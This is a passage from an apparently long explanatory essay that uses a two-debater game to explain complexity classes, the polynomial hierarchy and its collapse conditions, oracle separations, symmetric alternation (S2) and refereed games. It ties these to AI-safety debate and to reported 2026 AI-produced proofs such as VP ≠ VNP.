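A billion records would take 30 exchanges instead of 20, so the number of messages grows much more slowly than the data. Chandra and colleagues allow for this growth in their definition by letting the number of alternations be any function of the question's length n. *Complete Problems of Propositional Logic for the Exponential Hierarchy* (2016) uses the notation Σ_g for a machine that starts with "there is" and has g(n) alternations.

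| Rule for the number of alternations | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| log₂ n | about 10 | about 20 |
| (log₂ n)² | about 100 | about 400 |
| √n | about 32 | 1,000 |
| n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A debate with log₂ n alternations can settle everything in the polynomial hierarchy. If a family of questions needs ten alternations, every question with at least 1,024 symbols gets ten or more, and H can ignore the spare messages. There are only finitely many shorter questions, so their answers can be built into H. The same argument works for any fixed number of alternations. Since log₂ n grows more slowly than n, these debates also stay within PSPACE.

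The halving game illustrates what the extra alternations could add. If Alice splits the disputed stretch into n parts instead of two at each exchange, a fixed number k of exchanges can cover nᵏ steps, a polynomial number, so the judge could have run the computation alone. With log₂ n exchanges, the debate can cover n^(log₂ n) steps, which exceeds any fixed power of n once n is large enough.

### Why all the fixed levels together are not unlimited rounds

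The polynomial hierarchy has a level for every fixed number of messages, including 10 and 1,000, but a family of questions belongs to the hierarchy only if some single number of messages, k, is enough for every question in the family.

Alice and Bob can debate any quantified formula using as many messages as it has blocks. But to fix one number of messages, k, for all formulas, we have to choose k before we see the formula. The order of the choices matters, as it does in the game where the larger whole number wins, because whatever k we choose, some formula has k + 1 blocks.

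A single question doesn't have a level, because a judge who already has the answer needs no messages. Similarly, Fortnow notes that the ordinary 8×8 checkers board has only finitely many positions, so theorists study the game on an N×N board.

Combining the levels is therefore different from combining their hardest questions into one family, which is complete for PSPACE. If a better-designed debate could settle that family with a fixed number of messages, the same number would be enough for all of PSPACE. Nobody has ruled this out.

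Unlike stones in Hex, pieces in checkers can move back and forth, so a game on an N×N board can last for exponentially many moves even though each position has a short description. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit can answer exactly the questions that ordinary machines can answer in exponential time. Fortnow reports that J. M. Robson showed in 1984 that deciding who wins N×N checkers is among the hardest of these questions, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. Playing the game out would still settle the question, but the judge would have to watch exponentially many moves.

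## Whether each extra message adds power

Since the debaters can always waste a message, the classes line up like this:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ Σ2 ⊆ Σ3 ⊆ … ⊆ PSPACE

The symbol ⊆ means that the class on the right contains the class on the left. Theorists believe the classes all differ, but nobody has proved this for any two of them, not even P and PSPACE at the two ends. No proof therefore rules out that the judge could answer every one of these questions in polynomial time without hearing a debate. But theorists have proved a good deal about how the differences between classes depend on each other.

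### How closing one gap closes others

Suppose that P = NP, so the judge can work out alone whatever Alice could have shown with one message. Consider a two-message debate, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Once Alice has sent x, the only remaining question is whether Bob has a reply that makes H reject. This is an NP question about q and x, so the judge can answer it without Bob. That leaves a one-message debate, which the judge can settle without Alice in the same way. By repeating this step, Bun proves that if P = NP, every level of the hierarchy equals P. A debate of any fixed length would then settle only questions that the judge could settle alone.

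This argument doesn't cover debates in which the number of messages grows with the length of the question. Suppose removing a message squares the judge's running time. Removing ten messages then turns T steps into T¹⁰²⁴, which is very large but still polynomial. When the number of messages grows, so does the exponent, and the running time is no longer polynomial. So even if P = NP, such debates might settle more questions than the judge can alone.

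A gap could also close higher up. Suppose Σ2 = Π2, which means that it never matters who opens a two-message debate. In the three-message debate ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z), what remains after Alice's first message is a two-message debate that Bob opens. By assumption, we can replace it with one that Alice opens, with a different judge H′:

∃x ∃u ∀v H′(q, x, u, v) = 1

Alice now speaks twice in a row, so she can send x and u as one message, and two messages are enough. Longer debates shrink in the same way, one message at a time. Bun proves more generally that if Σn = Πn, all higher levels equal Σn. Theorists call this a collapse of the hierarchy to level n.

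A useless message therefore can't come before a useful one. Suppose the sixth message adds nothing, so Σ6 = Σ5. Σ6 contains Π5, because Alice can open with a message that H ignores. Σ5 then contains Π5 too, which makes the two equal, and the hierarchy collapses to level five. The seventh and later messages also add nothing, as long as the total number of messages is fixed.

The hierarchy would also collapse if it equalled PSPACE. The family of quantified formulas with any number of blocks would then belong to some particular level, say the twelfth, and twelve messages would settle everything in PSPACE. So if the hierarchy doesn't collapse, debates of growing length can settle questions that no debate of fixed length can. This could be true even if the hierarchy does collapse, because it could collapse to level two and PSPACE could still be larger.

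Proving that every extra message adds power would also prove P ≠ NP, because P = NP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. It may be harder than proving P ≠ NP, which would show that one message is better than none, but a second message might still add nothing.

### Sending a strategy instead of a reply

In the debate about VC-dimension, Alice could save a message if she had a short recipe that produced the right rule for any of Bob's labellings. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that such recipes exist for every debate of this kind if NP questions have small circuits, meaning that for each length of question, some circuit of polynomial size answers all questions of that length correctly.

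The assumption is weaker than P = NP because it doesn't require a fast way to find the circuits. Like trained neural networks, the circuits could take far more computation to find than to run.

A circuit that can tell whether a winning reply exists can also be used to find one. We fix the bits of the reply one at a time, and each time ask the circuit whether a winning reply begins with the bits chosen so far. Now take a question in Π2, where Bob sends x and Alice replies with y. Alice can speak first instead and send a circuit C that works out her reply to any x:

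∃C ∀x H(q, x, C(q, x)) = 1

Bob then names x, and the judge runs C on x and checks the reply. If the answer is yes, some circuit finds a winning reply to every x, and Alice sends that circuit. If the answer is no, some x has no winning reply, and Bob names it. Σ2 therefore contains Π2, and the hierarchy collapses to level two.

*Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026) uses a related theorem by Chee Yap. Yap proved that if "no" answers to NP questions always had short proofs that the judge could check using one polynomial-length hint for each question length, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

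Most theorists expect no collapse, so they usually read these theorems as evidence that the small circuits and short proofs don't exist. They also assume no collapse to prove other results. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026), for example, shows that if the hierarchy doesn't collapse, shallow Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network, can't represent everything that less restricted ones can.

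### Exact counting

Alice and Bob needed 100 exchanges to settle how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Could a better-designed debate settle any exact count in, say, four messages?

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP question, such as how many inputs crash a program. Seinosuke Toda proved that the whole polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, as Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A judge who could get exact counts on request could work out the result of any fixed-length debate without the debaters.

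If n messages were enough to settle questions such as "Do at least k inputs crash this program?", Alice could write out all the counts the judge would ask for, as she did earlier with the oracle's answers, using at most one extra message. Level n + 1 would then contain the whole hierarchy. So unless the hierarchy collapses, no fixed number of messages is enough for exact counting.

This applies to counting in general, but there may be a shortcut for primes because they have a special structure. Estimating is also much easier than counting exactly. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a fixed number of messages is enough to estimate a count to within, say, 1%.

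Irving and colleagues list counting among the problems in PSPACE and add that #P is strictly smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved. An algorithm with polynomial memory can check the candidates one by one and keep a tally, so PSPACE is at least as powerful as counting. But if P = PSPACE, the judge could compute every exact count in polynomial time, and the two would be equally powerful. A proof that counting is strictly weaker would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE. Their claim is probably true, and their theorem about debate and PSPACE doesn't depend on it.

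### What AI settled in 2026, and what remains open

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. OpenAI published its own proof later that day. Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean has verified.

The result is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Suppose there are n workers and n jobs, and the table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. Each way of pairing the workers with the jobs picks out n entries, which are multiplied together. The permanent is the sum of these products over all pairings, so it counts the ways to give every worker a job they can do. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. If two workers can each do both jobs, the permanent is 1 + 1 = 2 and the determinant is 1 − 1 = 0.

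A fast method exists for computing the determinant, but Leslie Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P. By Toda's theorem, a fast method for the permanent would therefore collapse the polynomial hierarchy to P.

VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications, provided the degree is also polynomial. The permanent is among the hardest families in VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no such circuits compute it. Anthropic's proof shows that any circuits computing the permanent need at least n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)) gates for some constant c. The exponent grows without limit, so no fixed power of n is enough, but it grows slowly and is only 10c when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower. The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson,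 2026).

This doesn't settle P versus NP because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. Fortnow gives the example of checking whether a circuit ever outputs anything other than zero. Trying random numbers is a fast and reliable test for an algebraic circuit in VP, but the problem is NP-complete for ordinary circuits, even those with only two layers of gates. He adds that the counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits is that circuits of polynomial size and depth around (log n)² can't count solutions. The new theorem doesn't imply even this, which would be a weaker result than showing that NP questions have no small circuits.

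Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *AI's assault on the impossible*, but they disagree about how close a proof is. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including neural networks with any setting of their weights. One reader objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months.

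Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard NP-complete question about formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables. After the VP ≠ VNP result, he raised it to 96%. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far".

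The known bounds for ordinary circuits support Fortnow's view. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that the best lower bounds for general circuits are only a little above three gates per input, while the usual route to P ≠ NP needs a lower bound larger than any polynomial. Maier also lists three theorems that rule out families of proof methods. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid one of these obstacles in the algebraic setting.

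We also don't know whether P equals PSPACE, which determines whether even the longest of these debates are more powerful than the judge alone. Ryan Williams proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that any computation of t steps can run in roughly √t memory. It follows that some problems that can be solved with about n units of memory take nearly n² steps. Proving P ≠ PSPACE this way would require reducing the memory from roughly √t to t^ε for every ε above zero.

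The results OpenAI released in October 2026 include one that lowers the exponent from 1/2 to 2/5 for machines with a single memory tape (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) covers randomised and quantum computations but saves only a factor of √(log t).

### A judge who can only look things up

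Theorists can prove that the gaps exist when the question is about a data source too large for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the examples of a ten-gigapixel image and the whole internet, from which debaters reveal small parts. They note that this works only if the debaters can't fake those parts.

In the idealised version, the data source is a list of N = 2ⁿ bits, each with an n-bit address. The debaters know every bit. The judge can look up any address but must finish in time polynomial in n. With n = 100, the judge might look up a million bits out of more than 10³⁰. Theorists call such a data source an oracle too.

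The judge alone can't settle whether the source contains a 1 anywhere, because even if every bit the judge looks up is 0, there could be a 1 at an address the judge didn't check. If there is a 1, Alice can prove it in one message by naming its address. This proves that, in this setting, one message is better than none.

Alice can't prove in one message that the source contains only zeros, either. Whatever she writes, the judge leaves some address unchecked, and the same message would still win if the bit there were 1. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed an oracle that separates P, NP and coNP.

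For longer debates, the proofs use circuits. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 if all of them are. Each of Alice's messages works like an OR gate over everything she could write, because she needs only one winning statement. Each of Bob's messages works like an AND gate, because Alice has to win against every reply he could write. The judge's verdict depends on only a few bits and adds one more layer. A debate with d messages therefore becomes a circuit with d + 1 layers.

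If each message has nᵏ bits, the circuit has 2^(nᵏ) gates, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If a question about the data needs many more gates than this for every k, d messages can't settle it. In *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015), Rossman, Servedio and Tan credit this link between circuits and the hierarchy to Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser.

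One such question is whether the number of 1s in the source is odd. Alice and Bob can settle it in n exchanges by repeated halving, as they did to count primes, except that Alice only says whether each half contains an odd or even number of 1s.

Andrew Yao proved in 1985 that a fixed-length debate cannot settle this question, because circuits with any fixed number of layers need too many gates to answer it. With a suitable data source, PSPACE is therefore larger than the whole hierarchy. Johan Håstad then found the best possible bound, showing that a circuit with d layers needs about 2^(c·N^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c is a constant.

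### A tree for each number of messages

To separate one level from the next, we need a question that is easy with a certain number of messages and hard with fewer. Sipser used what are now called Sipser functions, which are trees with alternating layers of OR and AND gates. In a small example with the eight bits 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1, an OR gate at the top joins the two halves, an AND gate in each half joins its two pairs, and an OR gate in each pair joins its two bits.

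| Half | First pair | Second pair | Value of the half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 OR 1 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 | 1 AND 0 = 0 |
| Right | 1 OR 0 = 1 | 0 OR 1 = 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |

The right half has the value 1, so the whole tree does too. Alice proves this by choosing the right half. Bob then chooses one of its pairs, Alice chooses the 1 in that pair, and the judge looks up only that bit. If Alice had chosen the left half, Bob would have chosen the pair with two zeros.

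In a tree this small, Alice could save a message by naming a 1 in both pairs and letting Bob choose which to check. But if every gate has 1,000 inputs, the tree covers a billion bits. The three-message debate still needs just three numbers of about ten bits each. To answer each of Bob's possible choices in advance, Alice would have to list 1,000 numbers, or about 10,000 bits. As n grows, the three messages stay short while the list becomes exponentially long.

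Håstad's depth hierarchy theorem of 1986 rules out a cleverer way to save a message. For every d, a circuit with d layers can compute a function like this with about as many gates as there are bits, but a circuit with d − 1 layers needs exponentially many. Since a debate with d − 2 messages becomes a circuit with d − 1 layers, a debate with d messages can settle something that one with d − 2 can't.

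This result compares debates two messages apart, but the collapse theorem extends it to single messages. The theorem holds for any data source, so if one extra message added no power, the next would add none either, and the two together would contradict the result. Every extra message therefore adds power when the data source is suitable.

Håstad built his data source specifically to separate the levels of the hierarchy, but Rossman and colleagues proved that a random one works too. If coin flips determine every bit, then with probability 1 each level is strictly larger than the one before. Håstad had shown that circuits with too few layers give the wrong answer on some inputs, but such inputs might be too rare to turn up in random data. Rossman and colleagues showed that these circuits do barely better than guessing on random inputs.

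They also cite Ronald Book's theorem that if the hierarchy collapsed with a random data source, the ordinary hierarchy would collapse too. Such a collapse would therefore have disproved the conjecture about ordinary debates. Their result doesn't prove the conjecture, though, because random bits contain nothing to analyse. In an ordinary debate, the judge can read the whole question and may learn something from analysing it, for example by studying a program's code instead of trying inputs.

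Other data sources remove the gaps completely. *Oracle Separations in the Fourier Hierarchy* (2026) considers a source that lists the answers to a PSPACE-complete family of questions. The judge can translate any question in PSPACE into one from that family and look up the answer, so no debate is needed. Because the gaps exist with some data sources and not with others, no argument that works for every source can settle whether extra messages add power. This limit is one of the three obstacles on Maier's list.

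A gap found with a data source can even be misleading about the ordinary case. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow describes a data source for which some questions that a quantum computer can answer quickly have no interactive proof. Without a data source, all such questions have an interactive proof.

### Formats where two messages are enough

In an interactive proof, a prover answers the judge's random challenges without an opponent. László Babai and Shlomo Moran proved in the 1980s that any constant number of rounds in this format reduces to two messages, a challenge and a reply.

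Extra messages can also stop adding power when there are two opponents. In *The Entangled Quantum Polynomial Hierarchy Collapses*, Grewal and Yirka (2024) studied debates in which Alice and Bob send quantum states to a judge with a quantum computer. Each debater may entangle a new message with their own earlier ones, linking the states so that the judge's measurements of them are correlated. Grewal and Yirka proved that two messages are then enough to settle any question that polynomially many can.

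The proof uses the same merging step as the collapse theorem. Quantum states can be mixed in any proportion, and the judge's probability of accepting varies linearly with those proportions, so a minimax theorem from game theory shows that Bob and Alice can swap the order of their last two messages without changing the result. Alice's messages are then consecutive, so she can send them as one.

These quantum debates are probably weaker than a debate that can settle every problem in PSPACE. They can settle only problems in PSPACE, and theorists conjecture that they can't settle all of them. Grewal and Yirka suggest that entanglement gives the debaters too much opportunity to cheat.

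The swap doesn't work for ordinary text because two strings can't be blended into a third. Grewal and Yirka also considered debaters who send probability distributions over strings, from which the judge draws at random. They proved that this version settles exactly the same questions as the ordinary hierarchy, so it collapses only if the ordinary hierarchy does.

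## When both sides speak at once or the judge asks private questions

The match between messages and levels depends on three rules: the debaters take turns, each sees everything said so far, and the judge stays silent until the end. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys many variants of polynomially long debates in which everyone sees everything, including one where coin tosses replace one of the debaters. All of these variants settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. When debaters can't see everything, small rule changes can alter which class of questions a debate settles.

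### One statement each

Suppose Alice again argues that some best itinerary is visa-free, and Bob argues that none is. Alice names a visa-free itinerary and Bob names any itinerary, without seeing each other's choices. Alice wins if her itinerary is at least as good as Bob's. If some best itinerary is visa-free, Alice can win by naming it, because no itinerary is better. If none is, Bob can win by naming a best itinerary, which is better than every visa-free one.

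In both cases, the side that is right has a statement that wins whatever the other side writes. Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, and Ran Canetti independently defined the class of questions that debates like this can settle, S2. A family of questions is in S2 if there is a polynomial-time judge H, reading statements of polynomial length, for which:

- if the answer is yes, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1
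- if the answer is no, ∃y ∀x H(q, x, y) = 0

We can picture a table with a row for each statement x that Alice could write and a column for each statement y that Bob could write. A cell contains 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. If the answer is yes, some row contains only 1s, and if it is no, some column contains only 0s. A table can't have both, because the cell where that row and column cross would have to contain both 1 and 0.

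The first formula is therefore true exactly when the answer is yes, which puts the question in Σ2. The second is false exactly when the answer is yes, so its negation, ∀y ∃x H(q, x, y) = 1, puts the question in Π2 as well. The same judge works in both cases, so who speaks first doesn't matter.

S2 includes every question that a judge could settle by consulting an oracle for NP. In the earlier example with a hundred questions about crashing programs, Alice wrote out the questions and answers, and Bob looked for a mistake. In Russell and Sundaram's proof, both debaters write out this record, with a crashing input for every program they label "crashes". The judge finds the first answer on which the two records differ. The records agree up to that point, so both answers are about the same program. The judge runs that program on the input that one debater claims will crash it, which shows whose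 answer is right, so a correct record wins against any record that differs from it.

### How much simultaneous speech can settle

Two simultaneous statements can settle fewer questions than two statements in sequence, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Π2 contains S2, the class of questions that simultaneous statements can settle. If S2 contained all of Σ2, the class for two statements in sequence, then Π2 would also contain Σ2, and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

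Cai (2001), in *S2p ⊆ ZPPNP*, proved a tighter limit. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for NP can settle every question in S2. It never gives a wrong answer, although it occasionally gives none. The algorithm builds up a list of statements for Alice and repeats these steps:

1. It asks the oracle whether any statement of Bob's beats everything on the list. If none does, Bob has no unbeatable statement, so the answer is yes.
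2. Otherwise, it takes a random sample of the statements that do, and asks for a statement of Alice's that beats the whole sample. If there is none, Alice has no unbeatable statement, so the answer is no.
3. If there is one, it almost certainly beats at least half of Bob's remaining statements, and the algorithm adds it to the list.

If Bob starts with 2¹⁰⁰ possible statements, about a hundred halvings at most leave few enough to check individually with the oracle.

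This algorithm can work out that Alice is right without finding her unbeatable statement. Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S2P*, proved that finding an unbeatable statement is as hard as any search problem in which a solution always exists and can be checked with an NP oracle. Finding one is probably much harder than deciding who is right, and a debate requires the debater to find one.

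S2 also gives a stronger version of Karp and Lipton's theorem. In the theorem's proof, Alice sends a circuit and Bob then names an x, but neither needs to see the other's message, so they can write simultaneously. Cai credits Samik Sengupta with noticing that small circuits for NP questions would therefore collapse the hierarchy to S2, not just to level two.

The debaters can also speak simultaneously in several exchanges, reading each other's statements after each one, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Russell and Sundaram extended their definition to k such exchanges, again requiring that the correct side can always win without randomising. These debates settle everything in Σk and Πk, since the judge can ignore one debater's statement in each exchange, but nothing outside Σ2k and Π2k. Debates with three exchanges therefore reach at least level three and at most level six.

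### Why debaters may need to randomise

Some simultaneous debates give neither side an unbeatable statement. One example uses the formula from earlier:

(a OR c) AND (b OR NOT c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

Alice sets a and b, Bob sets c, and Alice wins if the formula is true. She loses if she speaks first and wins if she speaks second. If they choose simultaneously, the payoffs to Alice are:

| Alice's choice | Bob sets c to true | Bob sets c to false |
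|---|---|---|
| a true, b false | 0 | 1 |
| a false, b true | 1 | 0 |
| both true | 0 | 0 |
| both false | 0 | 0 |

If Alice always makes the same choice and Bob knows it, he beats her every time. If she tosses a coin to choose between the first two rows, she wins half the time whatever Bob does. Bob can keep her from winning more than half the time by tossing a coin too.

In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues apply John von Neumann's minmax theorem to games like this. If both players can randomise, a player loses nothing by announcing their probabilities first, as long as the actual choice stays secret. The value of the game is Alice's chance of winning when both play optimally, which here is one half.

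A value of one half gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer. In other debates, the value is always at least 60% when the answer is yes and at most 40% when it is no. Fortnow and colleagues proved that these debates can't settle questions outside S2, even though they may have no row of 1s or column of 0s. The proof works because each debater can replace the coin tosses with a list of statements.

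If each side has 2¹⁰⁰ possible statements, it can come within five percentage points of its best result by choosing at random from a suitable list of about 14,000. Alice and Bob can each send such a list, and the judge can compute Alice's average result over all of the roughly 200 million pairs. If the answer is yes, Alice has a list that averages at least 55% against every list Bob could send. If it is no, Bob has a list that keeps her to 45% or less, whatever list she sends. In both cases, the side with the right answer can send its list as a single statement and win whatever the other side sends.

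Calculating the value exactly is much harder. Fortnow and colleagues show that it is complete for EXP, the class of questions an ordinary algorithm can answer in exponential time.

The judge can also toss coins. *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, requires that in a one-turn refereed game the side that is right can win with probability at least 2/3 against every opponent. These games still settle only the questions in S2, because the coin tosses can be replaced. First, the judge repeats the check until the verdict is almost certain. Then, in a construction by Russell and Sundaram, each debater sends a list of bit strings to use in place of the coin tosses. The judge combines each of Bob's strings with each of Alice's, and accepts if every string of Bob's has at least one partner on Alice's list that makes the check accept. The side that is right has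 a list that wins against anything the other side sends.

### Private questions

In a refereed game with private questions, the judge tosses coins in secret and sends each debater a separate question. Neither debater sees the other's question or answer. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that one question and answer per side are enough to settle every question in PSPACE, and that polynomially many are enough for EXP. Neither version can settle questions outside its class. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) credits Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with proving that such games can't go beyond EXP.

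The names of these games can be confusing because authors count turns differently. The table follows Gutoski and Wu, in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, who count a question and its answer as two turns.

| Game | What the judge does before the verdict | Class settled |
|---|---|---|
| One-turn | Receives one statement from each side | S2 |
| Two-turn | Asks each side one private question | PSPACE |
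| Polynomially many turns | Asks each side polynomially many private questions | EXP |

No one has proven that PSPACE is larger than P, but EXP is known to be. A judge who can ask polynomially many private questions can therefore settle problems that no polynomial-time judge could settle alone, such as who wins checkers on an N×N board.

### How secrecy replaces rounds

In the halving game, Alice and Bob take turns so that Alice has to name each midpoint before she knows which half Bob will dispute. If she knew from the start which step the judge would check, she could make that step correct and put the error somewhere else. With private questions, the judge can send all the challenges at once, as long as Alice doesn't know where the judge will test her answers.

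The method uses polynomials because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. If Alice gives the wrong line and the judge tests it at a point chosen at random from 1,000, the chance that the judge misses the error is at most 1 in 1,000.

*Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) builds on Feige and Kilian's method with a chain of claims that runs from the disputed answer down to a value the judge can compute. Each debater receives one package of questions about the chain. The judge computes the bottom value and uses it to test one of Alice's answers at a point hidden from her. If the answer fails, she has lied. If it passes, it is almost certainly correct, and the judge uses it to test Bob's next answer up the chain at a point hidden from him. The tests alternate between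 the debaters until one fails or the judge reaches the disputed answer. This works if at least one debater answers honestly, even if the judge doesn't know which.

The judge has more to do here than in an ordinary debate. Besides checking the answers, the judge has to write the questions, keep the coin tosses secret and make sure the debaters can't communicate. The judge also has a small chance of reaching a wrong verdict. The questions are about values of polynomials, and it isn't obvious what similar questions would look like in a debate about where to go on vacation.

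A debate can settle questions outside PSPACE only if the judge keeps something secret. Gutoski and Wu proved that if the judge's only messages are openly tossed coins, the debate settles nothing outside PSPACE, even with polynomially many turns. But in a proof with only one prover, open coin tosses work as well as secret ones. Gutoski and Wu also studied games in which the judge questions Alice and then Bob, each over many turns. These games settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. So unless PSPACE equals EXP, the judge must return to Alice after questioning Bob to settle every question in EXP.

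Much less is known about games in which the judge asks each side only a few private questions. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) lists as an open problem which questions can be settled in a fixed number of turns, for any number from three up. Two private questions per side might be enough to settle every problem in EXP, or they might settle nothing more than one per side does.

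A debater's memory also affects which questions a debate can settle. Feigenbaum reports that if Alice can't remember earlier questions and Bob can, polynomially many questions are enough to settle any problem in NEXP, the version of NP in which proofs may be exponentially long. Forgetting makes it harder for Alice to keep a false story consistent.

### Debaters who know each other's plans

Secrecy can also be one-sided. Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, imagine a voter who questions a Democrat and a Republican in private after the Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book. In their general format, k debaters alternate between the two sides. First, each debater in turn chooses an answer to every question the judge might ask, knowing the plans of the debaters who came before. The judge then asks each debater one question in private.

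Kiwi and colleagues limit the judge to a number of coin tosses proportional to log n, where n is the length of the disputed question, and each answer to a fixed number of bits. They prove that k debaters can then settle exactly the questions in Σₖ₋₁, so two debaters settle NP and three settle Σ₂. If the number of coin tosses and the length of each answer may instead be polynomial in n, two debaters settle NEXP.

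The level is one lower than the number of debaters because the judge can ask each debater only one question. The judge therefore can't check whether a debater's answers are consistent, and it takes an extra debater to make up for this. If each debater instead leaves a written record in which the judge can look up several answers, k records are enough to settle Σk.

Suppose Alice claims to have a proof that the judge could check by asking two questions. The judge asks Alice one of them, chosen at random. Bob receives both questions and has to report how Alice would answer each, which he knows from her plan. He doesn't know which question she received, so if he misreports an answer, the judge catches him at least half the time. If he reports both correctly, the judge can use them to check the proof. Kiwi and colleagues reduce the chance of error by asking many pairs of questions at once.

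This doesn't work if the debaters can randomise, because Bob then knows only how likely Alice is to give each answer. Kiwi and colleagues proved that, under the same limits on coin tosses and answers, two randomising debaters settle only the questions in P. The judge can ask so few different questions, and receive so few different answers, that it can write out the whole game and calculate its value with linear programming, without consulting the debaters.

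## How rounds trade against message length and the judge's reading

In the halving game, Alice names one state of a disputed computation in each exchange, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. Alice could instead name 99 evenly spaced states, which cut the disputed stretch into 100 parts. One such exchange narrows the dispute as much as between six and seven halvings, but Alice has to write 99 times as much.

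### Cutting a computation into many parts

Suppose the computation has T steps and the debate has r exchanges. If each exchange cuts the disputed stretch into k parts, a single step remains at the end when kʳ = T, so k = T^(1/r). Alice names k − 1 states per exchange, or r(k − 1) in total. For T = 1,000,000:

| Exchanges | Parts per exchange | States Alice names in total | Bits Bob needs to pick a part |
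|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 297 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 54 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | about 20 | 1 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few added exchanges. Adding a second exchange cuts Alice's total by a factor of 500, while going from six to twenty saves only 34 states. If a state takes 1,000 bits, she writes about a billion bits with one exchange, two million with two and 20,000 with twenty. Bob writes between 20 and 24 bits in total in each case.

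The judge can also take over part of the work. In *Alternation-Trading Proofs, Linear Programming, and Lower Bounds*, Williams (2010) describes how this works for a computation of nᵃ steps. Alice names nˣ states, Bob picks an interval between two of them, and the judge runs the remaining nᵃ⁻ˣ steps. A judge who can run 1,000 steps needs only one exchange for a million-step computation. The judge uses only the two states at the ends of Bob's interval, however many Alice names.

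The debaters can also save alternations with a step from one of Williams's derivations. Suppose Alice has divided a million steps into 1,000 parts. Bob picks one part and, in the same message, gives his own state-by-state account of it, ending in a different state from hers. Alice then picks a step in his account, and the judge runs it. If Alice's version of that part was right, Bob's ending must be wrong, so his account contains a false step for her to pick. If her version was wrong, Bob can give the true states, leaving her no false step to pick.

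This takes three messages instead of four, and in general r cuts take r + 1 messages instead of 2r. Six messages allow five cuts, so 16 parts per cut are enough for a million steps, compared with 100 in the simple version. But Bob has to write about as much as Alice instead of a few bits.

Theorists also use this trade to prove limits on ordinary algorithms. Suppose an algorithm with very little memory could take about nᶜ steps to decide whether a logical formula of length n is satisfiable, which is the standard NP-complete question. A judge could then do without a message by taking about tᶜ steps instead of t. Removing both messages from a two-message debate gives a computation of about t^(c²) steps. Splitting that computation into parts gives a two-message debate again, with about t^(c²/2) steps and the speaking order reversed. If c² were less than 2, every such debate could be shortened,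 which contradicts a theorem that debates can settle more questions when given more time. Satisfiability therefore takes at least about n^1.41 steps with so little memory. Williams reports that longer chains of the same moves raise the exponent to 1.801, and proves that they can't raise it to 2.

Engineers make the same trade when they design protocols for settling disputes over computations. *BitVMX* (Lerner, Amela and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for the Bitcoin network in which one party claims a program's result and another can challenge it. The two search for the first step where their records differ, and cutting the record into many parts reduces the number of challenges. Each checkpoint is a hash, a short fingerprint of everything the program has done so far, so its length doesn't grow with the program's memory. This relies on it being too hard to find two histories with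 the same hash, but the debaters in the theory have unlimited computing power and could find them.

### The limits of splitting

As before, a fixed number of exchanges covers only computations that the judge could have run alone. If a message can hold nᶜ states, r exchanges cover about n^(cr) steps, so covering 2ⁿ steps takes about n/(c·log₂ n) exchanges. For n = 1,000, Alice needs 1,000 exchanges if she cuts each stretch in half, 100 if she cuts it into 1,024 parts and 50 if she cuts it into about a million.

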